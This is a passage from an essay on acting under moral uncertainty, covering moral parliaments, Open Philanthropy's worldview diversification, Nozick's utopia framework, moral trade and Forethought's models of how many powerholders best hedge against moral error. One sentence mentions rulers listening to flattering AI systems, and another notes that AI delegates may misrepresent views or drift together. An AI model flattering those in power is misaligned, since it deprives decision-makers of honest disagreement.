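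But the lottery never takes place, so B's option wins with 40 votes against 30 and 30, even though 60 delegates consider it worthless. If A's delegates knew the real rule, they would immediately unite behind one option. Misleading them therefore brings back the counting problem. Rethink Priorities makes a related point about budgets. If delegates can choose between many slightly different allocations, each worldview will probably have its own favourite, and letting the most popular one win will give the same result as My Favourite Theory.

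Ranked-choice voting would solve the problem in this example by eliminating one of A's two options and transferring its 30 votes to the other, which would then win 60 to 40. But it can also eliminate good compromises. If delegates divide their first choices among seven options and all rank an eighth second, the eighth is eliminated first. Holding the lottery would protect both A and B from arbitrary counting, but the decision-maker would have to accept whatever it selected.

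### Delegates who misstate their preferences

Delegates in a proportional lottery have no reason to lie on the ballot if they can't make deals. A delegate's vote matters only if the lottery selects it, so she should vote for the option she thinks best. Bargaining gives delegates a reason to lie, because they can exaggerate how much they are giving up.

In the settlement example, suppose A's delegates claim that winning on new minds is worth 9 to them instead of 1. They now appear to expect 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 without a deal, so the simple swap, which gives them 9, looks like a loss. They can insist on winning on settlement plus a one in five chance of winning on new minds, which lowers B's expected value from 9 to 7.2.

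MacAskill replies, in a passage Rethink Priorities quotes, that moral theories aren't agents and can't conceal anything. A person who misreports what a theory implies deceives only herself. This answers worries about strategy well, but people do deceive themselves. Someone who enjoys pork, for example, might understate how wrong eating it is on the views that forbid it.

The reply is weaker still when one group supplies the numbers for everyone. When Rethink Priorities launched its fund, a commenter, Nick Laing, worried that the research team leaned towards animal welfare and global catastrophic risks, and that this could affect perhaps hundreds of subjective choices in the model. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities disputed this description and replied that the organisation publishes its assumptions so that critics can challenge specific ones. Publication helps people find biased numbers,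 but some views are hard to put into numbers. The model includes theories that don't judge acts only by their consequences, but Rethink Priorities calls its versions proxies because they approximate what those theories would recommend without following their reasoning.

Another approach is to have AI systems argue for the views in words. *Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduces a system in which language models play characters such as a deontologist, a consequentialist and a disability rights advocate, and debate cases such as which patients should get scarce ventilators. Such delegates could misrepresent their views without anyone intending it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that groups of identical models made more utilitarian judgements after deliberating together than they did alone. If delegates in a moral parliament drifted in the same way, utilitarianism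 would gain influence even though the decision-maker's credence in it hadn't changed.

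## How philanthropists have divided money among worldviews

The best-documented attempt to divide large sums among moral outlooks comes from Open Philanthropy, an American organisation that advises donors and recommends grants. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had helped them give away more than $4 billion by 18 November 2025, when it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), Coefficient Giving confirms that it still divides money among several "worldviews", a practice it calls worldview diversification.

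Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. This is broader than a moral view. A donor might decline to fund farm animal welfare because she thinks chickens don't matter morally, or because she distrusts any calculation that relies on guesses about chickens' minds. Dividing money among worldviews therefore hedges against mistakes about facts and methods as well as moral mistakes.

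### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, began with the case against dividing the money. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, estimated that its top charity could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns against cages could improve hens' lives by the equivalent of one hen-year for every cent spent. If a hen's year matters as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a human's year matters a hundred times as much, they still do 100 times as much good, and if hens don't matter, they do none. The two uses are unlikely to be about equally good, so dividing the money between them probably wastes much of it.

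Moral risk aversion would be one reason to divide money among worldviews, but Karnofsky didn't want to use it. An investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, whereas a foundation that backs the wrong worldview suffers no comparable penalty. He wanted Open Philanthropy to care only about the expected amount of good it did.

His first argument for dividing the money was that returns diminish. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good when given to an ordinary worldview. Giving all the money to the best worldview then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while dividing it evenly does 5 + 9 = 14.

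The best division is uneven, though. If returns diminish at the same rate at every scale, the best worldview should get about 53 per cent of the money and each of the others about 5 per cent. If the best worldview is 1,000 times as good as the others, it should get more than 99.9 per cent. Karnofsky accepted that a gap of this size would probably outweigh diminishing returns, and his figures for hens suggest that such gaps are possible. The argument therefore depends on his judgement that, all things considered, the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value.

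His second argument treats worldviews as people with different values who must agree on how to use money before they know who will have it. Suppose ten people each have a one in ten chance of getting all the money, which would achieve 2 for a single cause, while a tenth of it would achieve 1. If the winner funds only her own cause, each person can expect 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for hers. If they agree to divide the money evenly, each cause achieves 1 for certain. The winner then achieves half of what she could have for her cause, but before the winner is known, everyone expects to do better under the agreement. This argument doesn't require comparisons between worldviews, but it also relies on diminishing returns. If returns were linear in every worldview, each person would expect the same average result with or without the agreement, so it would appeal only to people averse to risk.

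Karnofsky's other reasons for diversifying were practical. An organisation that works in many fields can move money quickly when it changes its mind, because it already has staff and contacts there. It can also advise donors whose best guesses differ from its own, apply lessons from one field in another, and recruit a wider range of people. These advantages apply mostly to large funders, and Karnofsky didn't think someone giving $100,000 a year should diversify in this way.

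### Separate buckets

Karnofsky (2018), in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, proposed dividing Open Philanthropy's money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The main worldviews at that point were one focused on the long-term future and two focused on the nearer term, only one of which counted animals.

Karnofsky later raised two more objections to using a common scale. One was that the result can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a human and that it doesn't matter at all. If she measures everything in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average, and chickens are so cheap to help that they would probably receive most of the money. If she measures everything in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical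 number on the other, so the average is astronomical and humans receive everything. Karnofsky found it more intuitive to measure in human lives but knew of no clear principle for choosing the unit. A common scale also seemed unfair to people who distrust such calculations, since it would use the same kind of calculation to decide whether their distrust was justified.

Another argument for dividing money was that it lets a funder take unusually good opportunities under each worldview. In Open Philanthropy's example, campaigns for hens achieve the equivalent of five human life-years per dollar, if a chicken's year counts for 0.5 per cent of a human's. GiveWell's top charities achieve one human life-year for every $500. The funder then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would achieve two human life-years per dollar, a thousand times the usual rate for human charities. On a common scale,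 the hen campaigns still do more good per dollar. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway, because it would do an extraordinary amount of good on one worldview while giving up only an ordinary amount on the other.

Karnofsky wanted the size of each bucket to depend partly on credence, as it does under proportional shares, but also on how much would be at stake if the worldview were correct. He also suggested "fairness agreements", deals the worldviews would have made before anyone knew which causes would offer the best opportunities. For example, the long-term bucket might get more money if the risk of civilisation's permanent collapse proved higher than expected, and less if it proved lower. This preserves the insurance that is lost under Lloyd's theory, which recalculates old contracts with present evidence. But nobody made these deals, so staff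 have to imagine the terms, and he was unsure how to do that.

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy published the allocations it thought it would probably recommend, while warning that they could easily change:

| Purpose | Expected allocation |
|---|---|
| Long-term future | At least 50% of all available capital |
| "Straightforward charity" | About 10% of all available capital |
| Policy work | At least $50 million a year |
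| Scientific research | At least $50 million a year |
| Farm animal welfare | Substantial, but growth undecided |

"Straightforward charity" meant helping people in need without relying on speculative claims, in practice by following GiveWell's recommendations. The 10 per cent wasn't a credence in any worldview. Karnofsky thought less than 1 per cent would be clearly too little and more than 50 per cent too much, and that a visible commitment would help people like him trust the organisation's motives. Other board members worried that they might deceive themselves if they funded only ambitious projects. The policy and research budgets also had practical aims, such as attracting good staff and advisers.

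### How the allocations changed

GiveWell's top charities received $75 million for 2017. This was far more than a tenth of that year's giving, since Karnofsky, in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, put grants outside GiveWell's recommendations at well over $100 million. The planned tenth was a share of all the money the donors would eventually give. Half of that tenth would be a fixed 5 per cent of each year's giving, and GiveWell could choose when to use the other half, which it chose to spend quickly.

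By 2025 the sums were much larger. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reported total giving of more than $1 billion for the year, an increase of over 50 per cent. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, after staff concluded that better AI models had made experimental safety research more tractable. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) reported more than $400 million in grants to help people and farm animals.

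The largest changes since then have been in global health. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. By July it had raised this to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). On 30 November it added $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. The three-year total of $4.5 billion is roughly as much as Coefficient Giving had helped Good Ventures give to all causes before the change of name.

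None of this implies that Coefficient Giving became more confident in the global health worldview. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to spend faster. Coefficient Giving also expects other donors to enter the field, which would make each additional life more expensive to save, and wants charities to expand before that money arrives. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, calls the organization's increased giving in global health and wellbeing a "temporary surge".

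Money can move between causes for other reasons too. Coefficient Giving invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and now donates any shares it receives to a malaria charity as standard practice. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), the purpose is to keep its AI policy work credibly independent. The organisation's budgets are therefore a poor guide to its moral credences.

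Coefficient Giving's current account of the practice, *Worldview Diversification*, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an "animal-inclusive" worldview. It gives no target shares and acknowledges there is no precise formula. Its main argument is now that worldviews often can't be compared on a common scale, so Coefficient Giving generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each one. The organization accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

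The CEO's letter describes a somewhat different ideal, in which the last dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. The organisation tries to achieve this within causes and "sometimes across" them. The two ideals are compatible if, say, the benefits of vaccines can be measured on the same scale as those of reducing lead poisoning, but not on the same scale as those of helping hens. Someone still has to decide which comparisons are possible, and that decision can change where a lot of money goes.

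### The charge of inconsistency

Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that separate budgets can leave every cause worse off. Suppose a funder keeps its yearly budgets for animals and people fixed, even though opportunities change. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much good the last $1 million does for each cause, measured in that cause's own units.

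| | Last $1 million for animals | Last $1 million for people |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 2 |
| Second year | 4 | 6 |

The funder could move $1 million from people to animals in the first year and move it back in the second. Animals would gain 10 units and then lose 4, while people would lose 2 and then gain 6. Both causes would do better, and nobody would have to compare units for animals with units for people. By keeping the budgets fixed, the funder acts as if animals were worth less relative to people in the first year than in the second, although its values haven't changed.

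Letting the worldviews trade would solve this problem, much as Lloyd's agents do when they lend to each other. Sempere thinks the exchange rates would then depend on arbitrary features of the negotiation, and that a funder would probably do better to decide how much it values each outcome. He acknowledges that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are rudimentary, but guesses that better ones would cost less than $10 million, a small sum for a foundation with tens of billions. But research can't produce an exchange rate if the funder has no settled values or the worldviews have no common scale.

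Karnofsky's buckets avoid part of the problem without any trade between them. Each bucket holds a share of the capital that can be spent in any year, so the animal bucket could spend an extra $1 million in the first year and the human bucket could do the same in the second. Sempere's example is therefore a stronger objection to fixed annual budgets than to fixed shares of a fortune. But in practice Open Philanthropy also favoured stable annual budgets, because specialists need to plan and no single person knows enough to compare every grant. Stable budgets make the hedge easier to run but bring back some of the waste.

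Another criticism concerns the exchange rate. In 2024, *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* repeated an argument from the previous year that Open Philanthropy should give most of its near-term money to animal welfare. By the critic's count, animal welfare had been receiving about 17 per cent. The essay notes that most people who disputed the argument still thought an extra dollar would do more good for animals than for global health. One of them rejected Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals matter, but favoured animal welfare because so few donors fund it.

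Moving money to animals would not benefit both causes, so this objection is harder to answer than Sempere's. The critic argues that the split makes sense only if animals matter far less than most plausible views imply. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, agreed that the organisation had shared little of its thinking on the question. It was also unsure whether it should try to equalise returns between animals and people. If the worldviews have no common scale, a split can't imply the wrong exchange rate, but the organisation also can't use an exchange rate to defend the split. Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund instead compares the causes directly.

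### Who decides, and what they can learn

Open Philanthropy's experience suggests that an organisation can hedge without settling the theory behind it. Once each bucket has a budget and a standard, specialists can choose grants without deciding how much hens matter morally. Setting the budgets is harder. Under the 2018 plan, staff would write down their preferred allocations, discuss their differences and summarise them for the donors, who would make the final decision. Outside donors can also contribute to particular causes. Two of the organisation's funds already allowed this before it changed its name, and it then extended the option to all its focus areas. Donors other than Good Ventures provided more than $200 million in 2025. As that amount grows, the overall split will depend more on which donors join and less on one decision-maker's uncertainty.

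A civilisation would face a different problem from a philanthropist. Coefficient Giving describes even Good Ventures as "a tiny fraction of what's possible in philanthropy", so other donors can fund what it neglects. Coefficient Giving can also correct its mistakes. It raised one year's commitment to GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion in about seven months, and much of Karnofsky's practical case depends on being able to make such changes. A civilisation would lose that ability if its first allocation were permanent.

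Karnofsky also hoped that diversification would make it easier to judge the organisation's record. If it backed ten very different causes and none succeeded, that would be some evidence that it was doing something wrong. But this tests whether grants achieve their aims, not whether those aims were worth pursuing. Coefficient Giving reports that its grants have saved more than 100,000 lives and improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals. Even if both figures are right, judging whether the donors divided their money well also requires deciding how much a better life for a hen matters compared with a child's survival.

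## The case for many communities with different moral views

A foundation can divide its budget among worldviews because somebody controls all of it. A society might get similar protection without anyone deciding to hedge. If many groups hold power and pursue different values, some may get things right even if most don't, and the others can learn from or trade with them. Schwitzgebel's *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026) reports a version of this idea from the philosophers Olivia Bailey and Thi Nguyen. They think society gains when some people develop unusual moral visions, because a few of these prove to be real advances, even though most are mistaken.

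### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines a society of many communities. People can found any kind they like, join any that will admit them, and leave when they want. A community may restrict which books its members read or make them share their income equally, as long as it doesn't force anyone to join. A central authority stops communities from invading one another, settles disputes they can't settle peacefully, and protects each person's right to leave.

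Nozick argues that people differ too much for one way of life to suit them all. He lists dozens of people, including Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Bobby Fischer and Emma Goldman, and challenges readers to describe the society that would be best for every one of them. Another of his arguments is more relevant to moral error, because it applies even if one kind of society is best for everyone. People could look for that society by working out what it would be like and then building it, which Nozick calls a design device. Or they could generate many candidates and eliminate the bad ones, which he calls a filter device. Filtering usually takes less knowledge, since people can reject a society for a particular defect without being able to describe a perfect one.

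In the framework, people filter communities by choosing where to live. They try them out, then leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities collapse, while others attract members and imitators. People also remember what they tried, so they can revive a pattern they once rejected, whereas biological evolution can't easily bring back a lost mutation.

### Errors the filter misses

In *The framework for utopia*, Bader points out that people may stay in a community they think is second best because moving costs too much, or because a better community would need many people to move at once. People may also be too cautious to experiment enough. Nozick wanted a minimal state, which protects people's rights and does little else, but Bader argues that a larger state might sometimes do better by making it cheaper to move or by rewarding experiments.

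More seriously, the filter removes communities people dislike, which aren't always the ones that do wrong. People who are content in a mistaken future would have no reason to leave. Bader shows that, on Nozick's definition, a community counts as a utopia even if its members are happy there only because someone brainwashed them.

Many victims of moral error can't leave. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that oppressed groups achieved much past moral progress by protesting, striking and building movements. The about 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't do any of this, and digital minds designed never to complain wouldn't. Nozick found children a difficult case. Someone must ensure that they learn about other ways of life, but their own community may think it important that they don't.

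Moral views also tend to concern what happens everywhere. Someone who thinks killing animals for food is gravely wrong won't be satisfied by living in a vegetarian community next to a slaughterhouse. Bader concludes that the framework could in principle satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not their preferences about other communities. People who want to influence them without using force have to persuade or trade.

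### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) illustrates the idea with two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who gives about $100 a year to fight poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the same cause but eats meat, because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they consider much more important.

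People can trade even when they disagree completely about an issue. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Since the donations would cancel out, they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. The deal can work even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective. Rebecca would then expect the two original donations to help her cause as much as $500 given to her charity alone. She should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as at her own charity.

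Trade guarantees an improvement only by the standards of the people who trade. The result could be worse by the standards of a third view, which might be the correct one. Ord thinks this is unlikely to outweigh the gains, because people's moral views probably cluster near the correct one, if there is one. But if value is as fragile as Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model implies, a view that is nearly right could still miss most of what matters.

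Trust is another obstacle. Victoria has to trust that Paul will keep his promise and that he wouldn't have given up meat anyway. Contracts and deposits can help with the promise, but even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done. Some people might also start eating meat hoping that others would pay them to stop.

Attempts to create markets for moral trade have had limited success. In the 2000 and 2004 American elections, websites helped thousands of voters look for people in other states to swap votes with. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the Democrats with donations to the Republicans and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved legal questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to negotiate and enforce, which would remove some of these obstacles.

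### Hybrid goods

Two moral views are resource-compatible if the same resources can largely satisfy both. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of hedonists, who might care only about bliss, and objective-list theorists, who might care mainly about wisdom. Each group could build its own society, but together they might build one whose members are both very blissful and very wise. Moorhouse and MacAskill call something that serves both views this way a hybrid good.

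Suppose one group holds view A and controls 60 of the 100 units, and another holds view B and controls 40. If a unit spent on a hybrid good is worth 90 per cent as much on each view as a unit spent on that view's favourite, pooling everything to fund the hybrid good achieves 90 on both views, compared with 60 on A and 40 on B if the groups work separately. A hybrid good worth only 55 per cent as much on each view would still help. Spending 80 units on it and 20 on A's favourite would achieve 64 on view A and 44 on view B. If both views are linear, some deal benefits both groups whenever the hybrid good's percentages on the two views add up to more than 100.

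Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that linear views will often meet this condition, because the best use of resources on one view may be nearly worthless on another, as with the "happiness machines". Views that seem similar can be especially hard to combine. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, no single activity serves both. Each would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

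### Bodhisattvas and their rivals

If most groups are wrong and can't find hybrid goods, the hedge depends on whether anyone with power has the right values. In April 2026, Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* used a model suggested by MacAskill to estimate the best number of powerholders, the people whose values collectively shape the future.

In the model, bodhisattvas (a Buddhist term for those devoted to the good of all beings) are people who are strongly motivated to pursue the correct values. They want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse flourishing beings. Rivals have linear preferences that are incompatible with this goal, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. Easygoers have preferences with diminishing returns, so they may want a happy Milky Way but care little about anything beyond it. An extended version of the model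 adds destroyers, any one of whom would reduce the value of the future to zero.

Suppose there are no destroyers, most powerholders are easygoers, and all powerholders bid for resources in space at an auction. The easygoers buy nearby resources, leaving the bodhisattvas and rivals to divide the distant ones. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals have equal resources on average, the bodhisattvas secure a fraction *B*/(*B* + *R*) of the possible value.

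Let *p* be the chance that a random powerholder is a bodhisattva and *q* the chance that she is a rival. If a group includes at least one person of either type, the bodhisattvas' expected share is *p*/(*p* + *q*). The chance that a group of *N* people includes neither type is (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, and in that case the model counts the value as zero. The expected share is therefore

*p*/(*p* + *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>]

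In Forethought's example, one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. The formula then gives the results below. The standard deviation measures how far the share typically is from its average.

| Powerholders | Chance of at least one bodhisattva or rival | Expected share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 86% | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
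| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.04 |

At first, each additional powerholder is another chance to include a bodhisattva. By 100,000 powerholders, the bodhisattvas' expected share has levelled off at *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is one half in this example. Adding more people makes a very lopsided division less likely, which would appeal to someone averse to moral risk. The rivals still take half on average, so someone who cares only about the average gains nothing. If rivals were nine times as common as bodhisattvas, the expected loss would be 90 per cent, whether a million people held power or a billion.

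Forethought estimates how common bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses. Between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to doing good, 10 to 50 per cent of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and 1 to 100 per cent of those start with the right intuitions. The result ranges from one person in a million to one in four. If rivals are roughly as common as bodhisattvas, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about the same expected value, until the gains level off at between 100,000 and a million powerholders.

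The level of the plateau matters at least as much as how many people it takes to reach it. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists are only about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, then bodhisattvas would be about one in 1,000 of the people with linear preferences. If everyone else in that group were a rival, the expected share would level off at 0.001. In Forethought's model, too, a few bodhisattvas add little if more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

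### Moral public goods

Deals to provide moral public goods can also work, even when most people have linear preferences that conflict. A moral public good is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to extreme poverty. The researcher Paul Christiano coined the term, but the economist Milton Friedman described the idea in 1962, when he observed that people might be willing to help relieve poverty if everyone else did too.

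Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, published in February 2026, gives an example in which a million people each own a galaxy. Each person can fill hers with simulated copies of herself or with "consensium", a name for whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares. Each values her own copies a thousand times as much as consensium and barely cares about other people's copies, so she chooses copies if she acts alone. If everyone agrees to choose consensium, each person gives up one galaxy of copies for a million galaxies of something a thousandth as valuable to her, which is a thousand times better by her own standards.

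The model of moral diversity includes a general version of this example. Person *i* has the utility function

*u*<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *my*

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is what she spends on her own favourite good, *y* is what everyone together spends on the shared good, and *m* is how much she values a unit of the shared good compared with a unit of her own. If she alone moves one unit to the shared good, she loses 1 and gains *m*, so she won't do it when *m* is below 1. If *N* people each move one unit, each loses 1 and gains *mN*. The deal is worthwhile only if *mN* ≥ 1, or *N* ≥ 1/*m*.

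If *m* is one thousandth, the deal needs at least a thousand people. Forethought guesses that *m* is between one millionth and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On that guess, such deals become more likely as the number of powerholders grows, up to about a million powerholders.

Deals on moral public goods can produce much larger gains than deals on hybrid goods. If two people with equal resources find a hybrid good that is ideal on both their views, each can achieve at most twice as much as they would alone. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid good that is close to ideal on a hundred different views, whereas a moral public good only has to be something everyone values a little.

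But each person would do best if everyone else contributed and she kept her own galaxy for copies. Governments have usually solved this problem with taxes. Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts could replace taxes but found the problem surprisingly hard to avoid. With advanced technology, people might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people to fund the shared goods they vote for. Nozick would not allow this, because he thinks a nation may not force one community to give resources to another. His framework protects diversity, but people living under it could miss most of the gains from moral public goods.

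A commenter on Christiano's essay *Moral public goods* doubts that people value such goods for their own sake. The commenter argues that donors would try harder to coordinate if they really wanted to end extreme poverty, so they probably care more about seeing themselves as good people. Donors might instead fail to coordinate because they are tempted to let others pay, but the doubt matters because the deal offers nothing to someone who only wants to feel generous.

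People's preferences may also differ from those the model assumes. Many people today spend a fixed fraction of their income on moral causes, however much good the money does, so they wouldn't spend more on the shared good if it became effectively cheaper. Spreading power without coordination can even reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose everyone wants to keep one unit and give the rest to the shared good. A ruler with 100 units would give 99, but if those units were split equally among 100 people, nobody would give anything.

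Even when these deals work, they favour what many people value, and many people may value the wrong things. People may also prefer a deal with a smaller group. Forethought describes a nationalist who values benefits to her nation a hundred times as much as consensium. She would rather deal with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people, since the smaller deal is worth ten times as much to her. Other groups might agree to fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers. And a tax that pays for popular goods could take resources from a minority with better values. Moral public goods are therefore most useful as a hedge if most people care a little about the right things, whereas the bodhisattva model relies on a few people who care a great deal.

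### The costs of moral diversity

More powerholders also make it more likely that at least one is a destroyer. She might start a wasteful race to claim resources in space, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical process that could destroy the universe. Suppose one person in a million is a destroyer, and bodhisattvas and rivals are still one in 10,000 each. The bodhisattvas' expected share rises from 0.43 with 10,000 powerholders to 0.45 with 100,000, then falls to 0.18 with a million.

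Forethought guesses that between one person in 10,000 and one in 100 million is a destroyer, and finds that, if so, adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 brings no further benefit. But it thinks one person is somewhat unlikely to be able to do so much damage, because other powerholders could anticipate the danger and demand safeguards before letting anyone leave the solar system.

Diverse groups may also fight one another or fail to reach agreements. Forethought acknowledges these costs, but its calculations don't include the risk of war. The expected shares in the table above roughly indicate how much risk would be acceptable. For someone who cares only about the expected share, increasing the number of powerholders from 1,000 to 10,000 would be worthwhile even if it created a 75 per cent chance of a war that destroyed everything. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 would be worthwhile only if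 the added risk were below about 14 per cent, and going from 100,000 to a million wouldn't justify any added risk.

Majority rule is a simple way to prevent deadlock, but it can defeat the purpose of diversity. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values highly. A government strong enough to keep the peace and collect taxes therefore needs limits on what it can forbid. Nozick admits he has nothing new to say about how to control such an authority.

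Taking its models together, Forethought estimates that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. The estimate is very sensitive to guesses about hard-to-measure quantities, such as how many people would reach the correct values after reflection. It also depends on how well people can coordinate and whether one person could destroy everything. It assumes that the correct moral view is linear, and it leaves out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kinds of people who tend to seize it. Forethought thinks that accounting for these omissions, and for the possibility that the correct view has diminishing returns, would favour spreading power more widely, so its overall best guess is above a million.

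### People with power and people without it

Under a dictator, billions of people might hold a wide range of moral views while one person's values determined the future. People without power could still develop neglected moral ideas and argue for them, but Forethought doubts this would be enough. They might lack resources they need to work out their ideas, such as access to superintelligent AI. They might also avoid arguing too forcefully because they depend on the goodwill of the powerful, or the powerful might not take them seriously.

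A single ruler is also likely to be surrounded by people who are afraid to disagree. Equals can argue back, and Forethought expects most of the benefit from this to come from moving from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, provided they talk to one another instead of listening only to their own admirers and flattering AI systems. A larger group could include champions of rare views, who might notice a kind of value that everyone else had missed. A powerholder could also have AI systems develop the best case for every known moral view and millions of new ones. Forethought guesses that between one person in ten and one in 10,000 would do this, so it estimates that having more than about 10,000 powerholders adds little to the search for neglected ideas.

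All these numbers depend on the assumption that powerholders differ from one another as much as people chosen at random from everyone alive. A small group that seized power together would probably be much more alike, so a hundred colleagues from one company or government might provide little more diversity than a single ruler. Communities that exist only because a ruler tolerates them are also a weak hedge, since they can preserve different ways of life but can't decide what happens to the resources the ruler controls.

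## The case for postponing irreversible commitments

A decision-maker who can't tell whether view A or view B is correct may be able to wait before allocating her 100 units. If she studies the question first, she may later be able to give them all to the right view. Splitting the units makes her result safer but lowers the average, while waiting to learn more can raise it. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value".

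Waiting matters most when a choice is hard to undo. If a society could easily reverse a decision, it could act on its best guess and correct any mistake later. Claims on other star systems may be hard to reverse, since the first settlers could take almost everything and keep it.

### When waiting pays

Suppose the decision-maker would choose the correct view with a probability of 0.6 if she decided now and 0.85 if she decided later. If waiting were free, it would raise her expected result from 60 units to 85. But resources may go to waste in the meantime, and she may lose control of them before she decides. If *L* is the share of value she expects to lose in these two ways combined, waiting is better on average when

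0.85 × (1 − *L*) > 0.6

Waiting is better if *L*, the average share of resources lost by waiting, is below 1 − 0.6/0.85, or about 29 per cent. For example, if delay wastes 5 per cent of the resources and brings a 20 per cent chance of losing control of the rest, she keeps 0.95 × 0.8 = 76 per cent on average. Waiting is then worth 0.85 × 76 = 64.6 units, compared with 60 for deciding now. If the chance of losing control is 30 per cent, waiting is worth only 56.5 units and she should decide now.

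| Chance of being right now | Chance of being right later | Largest combined loss at which waiting still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 29% |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 50% |

How much someone should give up to postpone a commitment depends only on the ratio between their chance of being right now and their chance of being right after further study. Someone who is already fairly sure should accept very little loss, because their chance of being right cannot rise much. But if they have a 5 per cent chance of being right and could double it by waiting, they should be willing to lose almost half of everything at stake.

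The calculation also assumes that study could change her mind. With a credence of 0.6 in A, she might have a 64 per cent chance of ending up 85 per cent sure of A and a 36 per cent chance of ending up 85 per cent sure of B. If study could only move her credence in A to 0.85 or 0.55, however, she would choose A in either case and still be right 60 per cent of the time, so waiting would not improve her chance of being right.

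Losing control may not mean losing everything. If whoever took over would choose the correct view 30 per cent of the time, and delay wasted nothing, she could accept up to a 45 per cent chance of losing control. But small risks add up over a long delay. If she has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing control and everything with it, waiting is worthwhile only if she can reach 0.85 within about 35 years. A delay of 10,000 years would be worthwhile only if the annual risk were below about one in 29,000.

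### From the long reflection to viatopia

In interviews from 2018, collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but thought slavery was justified, and MacAskill suspects that people today are making errors just as bad. He imagined ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years, and in another interview he suggested perhaps a million years. Since civilisation might last for billions of years, he compared tens of thousands of years to the few minutes someone might spend thinking before choosing a career.

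In the meantime, society would commit only to things that seem good on almost any moral view, such as greater empathy and a better understanding of the facts. AI systems could supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill was sympathetic to the idea that there are moral facts, but still thought it reckless to tell an AI to find out what is right and then do it.

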